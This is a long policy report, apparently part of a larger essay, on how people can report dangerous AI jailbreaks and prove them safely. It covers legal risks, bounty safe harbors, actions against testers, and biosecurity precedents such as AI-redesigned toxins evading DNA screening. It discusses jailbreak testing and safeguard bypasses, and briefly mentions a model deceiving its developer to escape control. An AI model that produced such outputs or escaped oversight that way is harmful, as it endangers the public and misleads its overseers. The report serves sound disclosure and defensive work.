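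The Act is meant to fix this by letting the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorized testers a defense to certain offenses. These cover images of child abuse, extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and possession of "paedophile manuals", which contain advice on sexually abusing children. Testers could then check whether a model can produce such material or has been adapted to do so.

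DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that the Act became law on April 29, 2026, and that only some of it took effect on June 29. The power to protect testers was among those parts, but a tester is protected only after Parliament approves the regulations and the Secretary of State then authorizes the tester. The government can attach conditions, charge fees and make some breaches of the rules a crime punishable by a fine. The UK Government defends that last power by citing the sensitivity of the material and the risk that an authorized tester might ignore safety conditions.

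An ordinary user who comes across an abuse image would not be covered just for wanting to report it. But an authorized organization could move the legal risk and the work away from the reporter by accepting a written description and doing the testing itself. The US defense for people who destroy or report a small number of images is much narrower, since it doesn't authorize anyone to produce more images to test a model.

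### Terrorist and weapons information

The UK's legal protection for authorized testers doesn't cover terrorism offenses. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime, punishable by up to 15 years in prison, to collect or possess information likely to be useful to someone preparing an act of terrorism. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the person is a terrorist. A reasonable excuse is a defense, and since 2019 the law has expressly included academic research and journalism. An independent researcher or a worried user could argue that reporting a failure is also a reasonable excuse, but the law doesn't mention them.

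This conflicts with demands for proof of uplift. A vague or wrong answer about explosives is poor evidence of uplift and may not be useful enough to break the law. If an expert confirms that the instructions work, the developer has a better reason to act, but the expert's opinion is also evidence that the document would be useful to a terrorist. The safest report under section 58 describes the answer and leaves the developer to retrieve it from its own logs.

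US law depends more on intent. One federal statute makes it a crime to distribute instructions for explosives or weapons of mass destruction if the sender wants someone to use them in a violent crime, or knows that the recipient plans to. A private report to an AI developer would not normally meet either condition. Including the full instructions in the report therefore adds little criminal risk under this statute, though sending them may still be dangerous.

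The legal risk is harder to assess for nuclear information. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons unless the government has declassified it, and the restriction can apply to material a private person produced. It could conceivably apply to a correct design written by a model. The Act's main criminal penalties require intent to harm the United States or reason to believe the information will be used to harm it, which should protect most honest reporters. But the government could still seize or suppress the material.

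Export controls apply to some technical information about weapons, and sending it to foreign staff at a bounty platform may require a license. Companies and individuals can face civil penalties for violations even if they meant no harm. Information that is already public is generally exempt, but a reporter may not know whether a model's answer contains anything new. Reporting only that the model gave detailed help with a weapon, without including its answer, would not normally create the same problem.

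### What safe harbors promise

A safe harbor may remove some of these risks, but its terms determine how much protection a reporter gets. The most ambitious one for AI research is the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which HackerOne (2026) introduced in January as an option for companies on its platform. The table compares it with Anthropic's bounty terms, the Justice Department's policy and a 2024 proposal by Longpre and colleagues.

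| Protection | Who decides what is good faith | Jailbreaks for harmful output | Account bans | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's general bounty (May 2026) | Anthropic alone | Outside the bounty's scope | No promise | Anthropic |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbor (2026) | Company and researcher, with accepted good practice as a fallback | Covered, for AI systems in the program's scope | Limited exemption from terms of service | The company that adopts it |
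| Proposal by Longpre and colleagues (2024) | A court, afterwards, if there is a dispute | Covered | No bans for good-faith research | Companies that agree to it |
| Justice Department policy (2022) | Federal prosecutors | Unclear | No effect | Federal prosecutors |

A company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors, but it may make a prosecution harder. Under the CFAA, access is a crime only if it is unauthorized, and the owner of a computer can authorize it. In its bounty terms, GitHub expressly treats research that follows its policy as authorized under both the CFAA and the DMCA. It also promises not to notify police about accidental or good-faith violations. These terms wouldn't protect someone who had illegal images, because a company can't authorize anyone to break a law on child abuse images.

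Anthropic makes a narrower promise not to take legal action against people who, in its "sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow its policy. It generally presumes good faith if they follow its research guidelines. If Anthropic later changes the policy, the terms in force when a reporter disclosed the flaw still apply to them. The safe harbor does not specify whether the company may suspend the reporter's account.

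It is also unclear whether Anthropic's safe harbor promise covers jailbreaks. They are outside the bounty's scope, but the policy invites people to email them to Anthropic, so a reporter could argue that doing so follows the policy. Anthropic could answer that the promise protects research into flaws in its code, not its models. Anthropic could resolve this by adding a sentence that extends the promise to emailed jailbreak reports.

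A reporter who gathers extra proof could also lose this protection, because the research guidelines include Anthropic's rule against exploiting a flaw more than necessary. Someone who collects 50 answers to show that a jailbreak is general may have broken that rule, even if a bounty would reward the additional work.

### HackerOne's version and its adopters

The AI safe harbor protects testing for "safety bypasses" and unintended outputs, which makes it much more useful for jailbreak reports than an ordinary security promise. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action and to support researchers if someone else brings a claim over authorized work. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* also says that companies should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, or withdraw protection later over a disagreement.

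Adopting the safe harbor doesn't add systems to a program's scope, so a company can display the badge while leaving its main chatbot out. It also covers only systems that the company owns or controls. If a researcher tests one jailbreak on models from four companies and only one company has adopted the safe harbor, the other three have promised no protection. Proving that a failure affects the whole industry is therefore riskier than proving that it affects one model.

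HackerOne named no adopters in its launch announcement for the AI safe harbor. It listed Anthropic among the customers that trust HackerOne, but not as an adopter. In the May 2026 record of Anthropic's bounty, the fields for the AI safe harbor and HackerOne's older Gold Standard Safe Harbor are both empty, but this doesn't establish that Anthropic rejected either one. A reporter should look for the badge on a company's program page before relying on the protection.

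Uptake of HackerOne's older safe harbor suggests that companies may be slow to adopt the AI version. HackerOne introduced the older one in 2022. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) examined 590 programs visible to a researcher account in May 2026 and found that 171 (29%) had it. HackerOne now turns it on by default for new programs, but each company has to choose the AI version.

### The proposals by Longpre and colleagues

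HackerOne says its AI safe harbor is in line with proposals that Longpre and others have been making since 2024. In their 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues argued that developers should promise not to sue people who do good-faith research and follow the developer's disclosure rules (a legal safe harbor), and separately promise not to suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbor). Researchers need both, because someone protected from a lawsuit could still lose access to the model they were studying.

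The proposal covers any behavior that a developer's usage policy normally forbids, not only conventional security flaws. To protect accounts, a developer could let trusted universities or nonprofits approve researchers, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting safe harbors. After seeing an early draft of the paper, OpenAI widened its protection to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research," according to a post by several of the paper's authors for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

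Longpre and colleagues argue mainly that strict terms deter honest people more than criminals. A contract that forbids jailbreaking might stop a university researcher, but it won't stop someone planning an attack. To the objection that an attacker could claim to be a researcher, they reply that the protection they propose would depend on obeying the law and disclosing flaws responsibly, which people could check afterwards.

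That reply works better for lawsuits than for account bans. A court can examine someone's conduct months later without putting anyone in danger, but if a developer leaves an account open while it investigates, the user can keep asking for weapons instructions. This is a good reason to approve people in advance, which the authors also suggest. Advance approval doesn't help an ordinary user who finds a dangerous answer by accident, for whom a quick appeal after a suspension would be more useful.

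In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued to US policymakers that companies discouraged safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrated flaws. In 2025, Longpre and Appel presented a larger proposal from 34 authors that included legal wording developers could copy into their policies. Adopting such wording should cost little, so cost alone doesn't explain why a developer would leave jailbreak reports unprotected.

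### Known action against testers

Three documented cases come close to punishment for reporting a dangerous AI failure, but none is a lawsuit or prosecution against the reporter.

The clearest case of an account suspension involved copyright. Film artist Reid Southen and scientist Gary Marcus tested whether the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of film characters, and Midjourney suspended Southen's account. Longpre and colleagues cite the suspension in a paper that Southen co-wrote. The case shows that a company may ban someone who documents its product's failures, although a developer might respond differently to a private report about weapons.

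In September 2024, OpenAI threatened to cut off users who kept trying to extract the hidden reasoning of its o1 model, Benj Edwards reported for the news site Ars Technica. The safety researcher Marco Figueroa, who managed Mozilla's bounty program for AI flaws, was one of the users warned. OpenAI warned him for the testing itself, regardless of whether he had proved anything dangerous.

In the last case, The New York Times had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, using ChatGPT's outputs as evidence. OpenAI tried to get the lawsuit dismissed partly by alleging that the newspaper's testing amounted to hacking, as the post for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes. OpenAI was responding to an opponent that had already sued it, so this is weak evidence of how it would treat someone who emailed a safety report. But it does show that a company may use the way someone gathered proof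 against them.

These cases are one suspension, one warning and one accusation. They can't show how often developers act against reporters, because no public register records account bans or private legal threats. In a talk with the same title as the 2024 paper *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre says researchers have lost accounts at many companies. Developers could help show how common this is by publishing how many accounts they suspend during safety research and how many they restore on appeal.

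### Lower standards of proof in statutes

Lawmakers have mostly tried to regulate AI developers, not the people who test their models. Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, reviewed ten state bills on advanced AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four had become law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. The ten bills created no new offenses for researchers, but they also gave no safe harbor to authorized security research that used an advanced model.

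The laws may still affect researchers indirectly, because a developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has another reason to refuse a suspicious request, even if the user has permission to test the system. Disclose.io presents this as an inference, and developers were refusing such requests before the laws existed. Connecticut's law comes closest to addressing this by defining a cyberattack as unauthorized access. An authorized test is therefore not part of the risk the developer must plan for, but the developer can still block it.

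Some of the same laws accept much weaker evidence than bounty programs do. Under California's SB 53, members of the public can report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A report must include the date, a short and plain statement of what happened, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved a model in internal use. The law doesn't require a working exploit or even a transcript, so a report at the lowest of the five levels of proof can be enough.

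The state can ask for so little because a report only has to persuade officials to look into an incident. But SB 53 covers a narrow range of failures. Most critical safety incidents involve a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which California defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to escape control may also qualify, even if no one is hurt. Barton-Cooper's screenshots of chemical weapons instructions probably wouldn't qualify unless someone had used such instructions to cause a catastrophe.

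The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed in 2025 also set a standard lower than proof. It gave a developer 72 hours to report a safety incident after learning enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one had occurred, so the developer couldn't wait for its engineers to reproduce the failure. If companies accepted the same standard from outsiders, a credible transcript would often be enough to start an investigation.

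SB 53 gives a similar benefit to some whistleblowers. It protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They don't have to be right or produce an exploit. The protection doesn't extend to outside researchers, so an employee who gives an honest but mistaken warning may have a stronger legal position than an outsider who can reliably jailbreak the model.

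## How biosecurity handles dangerous findings

Biologists were debating how to report dangerous findings long before people began jailbreaking chatbots. Their problem can be worse than an AI tester's, because the most convincing proof that a virus could spread between people may be the virus itself. They have developed informal norms for sharing such findings, and US law also requires laboratories to report certain accidents without having to prove much.

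### Kinds of information hazard

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, cataloged the ways true information can do harm. Some of the harm comes from data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal germ. Sometimes a general idea is enough for a capable person to work out the details, and showing that something is possible can help others do it. Drawing attention to information can be harmful even if it is already public, because an attacker with many options learns which ones experts fear most. In the homework helper example, the student's exact prompt is data, the approach behind it is an idea, and a news story about how easily the helper writes essays draws attention.

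Data is easier to redact than ideas. Anyone who sees a report with the prompt and answer blacked out still learns that a particular model will help with a chemical weapon. That is a reason to send even a redacted report privately, although leaking it would do far less damage than leaking the full answer.

Bostrom also warned that clumsy secrecy can backfire, because an enemy who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. The British government's attempt to ban the memoir *Spycatcher* in the 1980s turned a rather dull book into a bestseller. Bostrom added that serious researchers may avoid a subject that attracts cranks, for fear of being taken for cranks themselves. Honest reporters might likewise avoid a triage team that receives many wild claims. Bostrom aimed only to list such harms, and did not estimate how common they are or weigh them against the benefits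 of openness.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues that the right amount of secrecy depends partly on who might misuse a finding. If the likely attackers are few and expert, they probably already know any easily discovered fact, so publishing it helps defenders and gives attackers little. Publishing the same fact is riskier when the attackers are many and unskilled, because most of them may be unable to discover it alone. Jailbreaks seem closer to the second situation, since millions of people can type a prompt that very few could have devised.

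Lewis and colleagues also suggest ways to judge how hazardous a finding is. A finding is hazardous if it gives someone a significant ability to do harm beyond what is already widely available, which is close to the idea of uplift. If an attack needs several pieces of knowledge, the hardest piece to discover is the most dangerous to reveal, and any one piece is less dangerous while many others remain unknown. A finding can also become more hazardous over time, such as when a technique it depends on is about to get much cheaper.

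When nobody knows how hazardous a finding is, Lewis and colleagues generally favor caution, because underestimating a danger usually does more harm than overestimating it. They add that information clarifying the hazard is very valuable in such cases. This gives AI developers a legitimate reason to want better proof, but also a reason to help produce it instead of closing the report.

### Why the least cautious person decides

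A finder who carefully weighs the risks of publishing can still be overtaken by someone less careful. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and all of them kept it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it, because they believed that nuclear secrecy was doing more harm than publication would. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to show that when many people can each release something, the person who most favors release decides for everyone.

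In their model, everyone means well, but each person's estimate of the value of publishing contains a random error. Suppose that publication would do harm, and that the typical error (one standard deviation) is as large as the harm. Each person then has about a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would do good. If several people decide separately, the formula for the odds of seeing a rare failure, with p at 0.16, also gives the chance that at least one of them publishes:

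| People who could publish | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

The same thing could happen with a jailbreak that twenty people discover independently. Nineteen might report it privately and wait, and the twentieth might post it on X because they sincerely believe the public needs to know.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who could each publish a dangerous finding could pool their evidence before anyone acts, or each demand a higher expected benefit before acting alone. In a version of their model where publication is as likely to be good as bad, someone deciding alone should publish if they estimate any net benefit. If four people could each publish, each should wait for an estimated benefit at least as large as the typical error in such estimates. People can also defer to a law, a vote or an existing institution,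 even if they privately disagree with the result.

Pooling evidence about a hazardous finding can spread dangerous information, because a finder who asks colleagues whether to publish reveals the finding to them. Bostrom and colleagues therefore suggest that someone who can't safely consult others could imagine how everyone able to release the information would vote, and follow the expected result.

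The unilateralist's curse also applies in reverse when any one person can block something. If a jailbreak affects four companies' models and the finder has agreed to publish only when all four consent, the most reluctant company decides whether the finding is published. A fixed publication deadline prevents one company from holding it back indefinitely.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history is a problem for their theory of the unilateralist's curse. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with the same access presumably thought a leak would be wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply posted online, builds its argument on that admission. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember successful unilateral acts better than failed ones, and that past societies may have been so deferential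 that a little recklessness helped. They also consider including everyone affected by a decision in the imagined vote. For a weapons jailbreak, that would include most of the public, who might well vote to learn that the failure exists and that the company ignored it, but probably not to publish the prompt.

### Norms for sharing a dangerous finding

Specific data usually helps an attacker more than a general description does, so a finder should share only as much detail as the recipient needs to act. The finder should share the hardest-to-discover details last.

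Dangerous findings should go to the people who need them to act on the danger. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, writing about biological research on the Effective Altruism Forum, point out that telling one key researcher can sometimes bring almost all the benefit of sharing an idea while avoiding most of the risk. Each person added to a mailing list increases the risk, even if everyone on it is trustworthy, because any of them could expose the information by accident, for example by losing a laptop.

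The unilateralist's curse is a reason to consult someone before disclosing a finding more widely. A finder who thinks a company has been too slow may be right, but should first ask at least one informed person who has no stake in the answer.

Under these rules, a developer that asks for a working exploit should be able to name a step, such as a repair, that it can't take without one. A reviewer's curiosity about how much further the model would go isn't a good enough reason to ask.

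### What secrecy costs

The main objection to secrecy is that it also keeps information from defenders and from people who could find mistakes in it. Lewis and colleagues give an example from 2013, when researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. The researchers wrote that no existing antitoxin neutralized it, so they withheld its genetic sequence with the journal's agreement.

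That decision looked responsible, but it limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received the bacteria, they found that the toxin was less unusual than the researchers had thought and that an existing antitoxin worked against it. An AI developer could similarly protect a mistaken claim by keeping a jailbreak report so confidential that no chemist ever told it the model's alarming answer was wrong.

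Secrecy can also lead people to repeat a dangerous experiment by accident. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations altered the mousepox virus and found that it killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so critics feared that publication would show how to defeat the smallpox vaccine. The Australian government judged publication safer, largely because another group might otherwise make the same change to a contagious virus without expecting the result. Some experts later credited the paper with encouraging work on smallpox drugs. Others at the same institution thought the outcome was predictable and nobody should have done the experiment.

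Lewis and colleagues think botulinum toxin would make a poor weapon of mass killing, so faster checking probably justified at least limited disclosure. They think the argument for publishing the mousepox result has to be much stronger, because a vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilization. They count "raising the alarm" as a real benefit of publication, but they require more of that benefit when the worst case is more severe.

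### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In September 2011, Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made the H5N1 bird flu virus contagious between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached the same general conclusion through a different experiment. H5N1 rarely passes from person to person, but of the 860 confirmed human cases that the World Health Organization (WHO) counted between 2003 and 2018, 454 (53%) were fatal.

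The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity reviewed the papers and recommended against publishing them as written. Flu researchers paused this type of work, and the American and Dutch governments, the WHO and professional societies held meetings to discuss a response. The board changed its advice after seeing revised versions, and the journals published both papers in 2012. Lewis and colleagues write that the arguments for and against publication remain largely unresolved. Supporters said health agencies needed to know which viral changes to look for in wild birds. Opponents said the papers made it easier to create a dangerous strain and that the scientists had created an unnecessary risk.

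Fouchier's result had the same strengths and drawback as a working exploit. Researchers already knew that the changes in his virus occurred separately in natural strains, which suggested that a single strain might acquire them all, but only an experiment could show that the combination spread between animals. The experiment also produced a contagious virus that a laboratory had to contain, and redacting the paper could not remove that risk.

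The government reviewed the hazard only after the work was finished and the papers written. By then, anyone following the public fight over what to remove could learn which details mattered. Lewis and colleagues conclude that people should predict which work is likely to produce hazardous information and decide how to handle it before they start. The US government later adopted policies for vetting some proposed research before funding it. In AI, the equivalent would be for a reporter and a developer to agree on what evidence is worth producing before the reporter collects ten weapons protocols.

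### Ordering pieces of the 1918 flu virus

A later test examined a safeguard, so it could be done without making a virus. Companies that make DNA to order are supposed to notice when a customer requests genetic material from a dangerous germ. To find out whether they did, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 suppliers. They describe the test in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2026). According to a news report carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, the screening practices they tested date from October 2023.

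The customer used a pseudonym with no publications in molecular biology. The delivery address was an office, and the supposed employer was a nonprofit with no laboratory. Thirty-six of the 38 suppliers shipped fragments anyway, and together they sent enough to encode the virus several times over. Some of the orders also contained genetic material for the poison ricin. Only one of the 36 suppliers asked for evidence that the customer had authorization, because it had noticed the ricin material, and it then shipped the influenza fragments without comment.

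The researchers never assembled the virus. To check that someone could join the pieces, they ordered and joined harmless DNA that behaves the same way in the laboratory but can't produce the virus's proteins. The test showed that the fragments were usable, and it produced nothing illegal or infectious. It did not show how many people could turn the assembled DNA into a live virus, a step the researchers acknowledge is harder. It is also uncertain how much damage the virus would do now, because exposure to related modern strains gives people some protection.

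The government knew about the test in advance. In *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, Esvelt (2024) told a US Senate committee that the team had acted "with FBI approval". The published paper states only that law enforcement was explicitly aware of the orders. Either approval or awareness would give the team far better protection than an AI tester has when a jailbreak attempt triggers a developer's filter.

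Edison and colleagues notified the suppliers privately and waited more than 90 days before publishing, as is customary in software security. But the warnings did not ensure that suppliers fixed the flaw. Several weeks after law enforcement contacts expected to have spoken with every supplier, the team sent undisguised orders to eight US suppliers outside the industry's main screening group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, and all eight shipped the fragments.

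The test couldn't establish whether most suppliers had missed the sequences or had seen them and chosen not to ask questions. Several consortium members later told the researchers that their software had detected the sequences. They had shipped the fragments anyway because each was legal and harmless on its own, and because customers who faced delays would go to a less careful competitor. These suppliers resemble the AI companies that exclude jailbreaks as expected behavior, because a better demonstration wouldn't have changed their decision.

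Legal pressure seemed to change suppliers' behavior. Edison and colleagues report that screening tools became much more common among suppliers serving French researchers after France publicized its rules on DNA fragments in 2024. Some of these suppliers had earlier turned down free tools.

### AI-designed proteins and ten months of quiet repair

The case closest to an AI bug report began at Microsoft in the fall of 2023. Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, asked Bruce Wittmann, a scientist on his team, whether freely available AI tools could redesign a toxic protein so that DNA suppliers' screening software no longer recognized it. They produced thousands of redesigned versions of ricin on a computer. Two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran the designs through their own software, which did not detect them, according to Microsoft's *The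 Paraphrase Project*.

Horvitz could reach the right people quickly. In a Microsoft Research podcast, he describes approaching Twist's chief executive, who put him in touch with the head of its biosecurity program. The team also shared its first paper quietly with a few trusted contacts, including some in government. Horvitz's work with the White House's science office connected him with its biosecurity staff, one of whom called the finding the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, a software term for a flaw that defenders don't yet know about.

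The group then organized its response like a computer emergency team. Jacob Beal, who worked on screening software at the defense contractor RTX, kept asking whom they could safely tell. The group decided that anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to be included. Excluding such people would have protected very little, and the group would have lost their help.

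Wittmann recalls that the major screening platforms had a first fix within a week or two. But a fix for one toxin might not work for others, so the team expanded the test to 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and the rest from viruses. The whole private repair effort took ten months, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. Around July 2024, the team told DNA suppliers worldwide about the flaw and where to get the improved software. A preliminary paper followed in December 2024, and *Science* published the full study by Wittmann and colleagues in October 2025.

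Nobody made any of the redesigned toxins. The researchers used software to predict the shapes of about 70,000 proteins and estimate which were most likely to keep their function. This was enough to prove that the screening software missed designs it should have caught, and it gave the software's makers something to test a fix on, but it couldn't prove that the designs would have poisoned anyone.

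Deciding what to publish took much longer than the first repair. Some experts advised full disclosure and others advised saying almost nothing. When the team submitted its paper with sensitive details removed, the journal's reviewers asked the team to restore some of them. Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, says readers found the work more persuasive than other papers on the subject because it contained real data. Scientific review can therefore impose its own proof burden, even after the people responsible for the fix are satisfied.

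The team and IBBIS settled on controlled access. They sorted the withheld material into three tiers: the redesigned sequences, the sequences with a record of which ones the software had caught, and computer code. For each tier, they asked what the material would let someone do that public tools didn't already allow. A committee reviews requests, and people with a recognizable affiliation and a good reason should usually get access. Anyone it refuses receives the reasons and can reply. *Science* accepted this arrangement in place of full publication.

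### Demands for a real demonstration

After the repair, some scientists still wanted to know whether the original danger had been real. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues set out to answer this in a laboratory in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*. Their abstract says the flaw's severity is unclear because the first study involved no experiments, and another version says such testing "is required".

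The researchers used harmless proteins as stand-ins. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) explain in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* that the results suggest current design tools may not be good enough to make a protein that still works but differs enough from the original to escape the repaired software. The researchers also tested the repaired software on short pieces of the redesigned sequences. Two of the four tools handled these well without further changes, and upgraded versions of the other two did better.

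The software makers repaired the flaw before anyone knew how much it would have helped an attacker. The laboratory test came later and used safe materials. If the software makers had first demanded proof of a working toxin, someone would have had to make one while the flaw was still unrepaired.

Biologists have not always been so restrained. In 2017, researchers used legally purchased DNA to recreate horsepox, a relative of smallpox that does not harm people, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*. Critics blamed them for publishing a way to make smallpox. According to *Synthetic viruses*, a committee of the journal publisher PLOS concluded that the study used known methods and gave no new information that specifically enabled anyone to make smallpox. Even so, Bostrom's point about demonstrations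 still applies, because showing that known methods work can encourage someone who doubted they would.

The table puts the same questions to each of the four main cases.

| Case | What researchers showed | What they made or kept | Who checked it | What they withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botulinum toxin (2013) | A toxin that seemed to resist every antitoxin | Cultures of a natural bacterium | Other laboratories, which found errors | The genetic sequence |
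| H5N1 bird flu (2011–12) | The virus could spread between mammals | A contagious virus | A government advisory board and the journals | Nothing in the end, after months of dispute |
| 1918 flu fragments (2023) | 36 of 38 suppliers shipped | Unassembled fragments, and harmless DNA for the assembly test | Several suppliers confirmed that they had shipped | The findings, for more than 90 days |
| AI-designed proteins (2023–25) | Screening software missed redesigned toxins | Computer files | Suppliers and software makers, on their own systems | Sequences, test results and code, except from approved applicants |

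The two tests of DNA suppliers produced the least dangerous material because they checked a safeguard. A supplier that ships a fragment without asking questions has failed whether or not anyone could turn the fragment into a weapon.

### Reports that an accident or a suspicion triggers

Laboratories that hold the most dangerous germs have to report problems before they understand them. The US Select Agent Regulations control who may possess, use or transfer listed germs and toxins, and some of the genetic material that can produce them, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (2026). The list has 63 entries, according to *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report from the think tank CSIS.

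A registered laboratory that discovers the theft or loss of a listed agent must immediately notify the federal program and the police, even if it has since found the missing material. It must also immediately notify the program of any release that exposes a worker or gets past the main containment barriers. The first notice covers basic facts such as the agent's name, the estimated quantity, the time and the place, and a fuller form follows within seven days. Staff must alert the laboratory's official in charge even earlier, when they notice suspicious people or activities, or signs that someone has altered the inventory.

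The government settled how dangerous the agent is when it listed it, so the person reporting has to establish only that something has gone wrong with the agent. The laboratory does not have to show that a thief exists, that anyone is ill or that the missing vial could start an outbreak.

There is no official list of dangerous AI answers, but bounties with fixed questions come close. OpenAI has decided that a detailed answer to any of its five biology questions is unacceptable. If a user sent in a transcript that answered one of them, the company could open an investigation without further evidence of harm and would only have to establish that its model wrote the answer.

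This arrangement is a limited model for outsiders because the duty to report falls on registered laboratories, which know what they hold and could lose their registration by staying silent. A neighbor who worries about a laboratory has no such duty and no special channel. Under the same principle, an AI developer would have to tell an authority about a credible weapons transcript without waiting for its engineers to reproduce it. Lists can also miss new dangers. CSIS warns that screening DNA orders against lists will probably fail to catch AI-generated sequences that match nothing on them.

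### US rules on dangerous research in 2026

US oversight outside the select agent program is much weaker than this comparison may suggest. A July report by the Congressional Research Service found that, apart from that program, no single federal law enforces biosafety and biosecurity, according to a summary by Legis1 (2026), a news service that covers Congress. The remaining oversight is a mix of federal guidance and industry self-governance.

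A May 2025 executive order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise the government's 2024 policy on research that could be misused, and 90 days to revise its framework for screening DNA orders. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service could not determine whether the office had revised either one.

DNA suppliers mostly screen orders voluntarily. A federal bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026, would make them screen both orders and customers, and a California bill, AB 1864, has similar aims, according to The Scientist's *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Edison and colleagues want the government to add short fragments to the select agent list under lighter rules, with simple online registration for researchers. They believe the health secretary could do this for human viruses without a new law.

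Esvelt complained in testimony that the agencies that fund risky biological research also regulate it, and that the advisory board that reviewed the bird flu papers reports to a department whose research it is meant to oversee. Esvelt asked Congress for an independent board that would include security specialists and members of the public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave make much the same objection to AI developers grading reports about their own models.

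### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Biosecurity's main advantage is that people who find a dangerous flaw can often identify someone suitable to tell. Horvitz and Wittmann could go to a consortium whose members already screened orders, to software makers that could write a fix, and later to a nonprofit that could vet requests for their data. The MIT team could tell law enforcement before placing an order. Planned tests of suppliers may make this more routine. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a project, scheduled for 2024 and 2025, whose organizers intended to consult suppliers, police and national security agencies on the design.

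These advantages helped people who already had standing. Horvitz was a senior executive at one of the world's largest companies, and Esvelt is an MIT professor. A graduate student with the same files might have received only an automated reply. The ten-month repair is therefore better evidence of what a good process can achieve than of how biosecurity treats unknown reporters.

The comparison fails most clearly when someone tries to reproduce a result. To confirm that an altered virus spreads, a second laboratory has to make or import the virus, and an accident could infect people. An AI developer can rerun a prompt privately. The rule about sharing the least detail therefore applies differently to AI. A biologist should usually describe the result and hold back the method, while someone reporting a jailbreak can often send the prompt through a secure channel and leave out the model's dangerous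 answers.

A jailbreak prompt can also be disclosed sooner than biological information, because a developer can block the prompt. In 2005, US government researchers published the genetic sequence of the 1918 virus, and Esvelt notes that the sequence gave his team the blueprint for the test nearly two decades later. A developer that receives a model's answer containing correct biological instructions should protect them as a biologist would protect a dangerous sequence.

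A biological plan also requires laboratory work before it can hurt anyone, which is why Alexanian regards DNA suppliers as a useful checkpoint. Code for a cyberattack needs no comparable step, so a developer that receives a report of a cyber jailbreak may have less time to consult widely than Horvitz's team had.

The norm about consulting others may be the hardest to transfer to AI. A university biologist can usually ask a biosafety officer, a funder or a journal editor before sharing a worrying result more widely. A nurse who gets a dangerous answer from a chatbot at home has no one whose job is to give that advice. CERT/CC might help if the nurse had heard of it, but it would still need someone qualified to judge whether the answer was dangerous.

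## Ways to prove a failure without spreading dangerous material

A nurse who received one dangerous answer, or a researcher who has a working jailbreak, can often prove the failure without sending anyone weapons instructions. Most of the safer methods leave it to the developer to reproduce the dangerous output, since the developer already has the model and can rerun a prompt in private. Some of these methods come from software security, and several have only been proposed for AI.

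### A harmless proof from software security

In July 2026, three researchers at the security company Hacktron combined two flaws to take over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, which gave them access to OpenAI's private code. To prove they had access, they used an employee's account to open a pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues can accept or reject (Jaiswal, Pedhapati and Maini, 2026, *Hacking OpenAI*). The request did no damage, but only someone with access could have opened it, and OpenAI's staff could see it in their own system. The researchers chose this proof to avoid learning anything sensitive.

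They had reported the flaw through Bugcrowd a few hours earlier, and they added the pull request to that report as stronger evidence. They also messaged friends at OpenAI, then stopped testing. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first submission and later paid $6,500.

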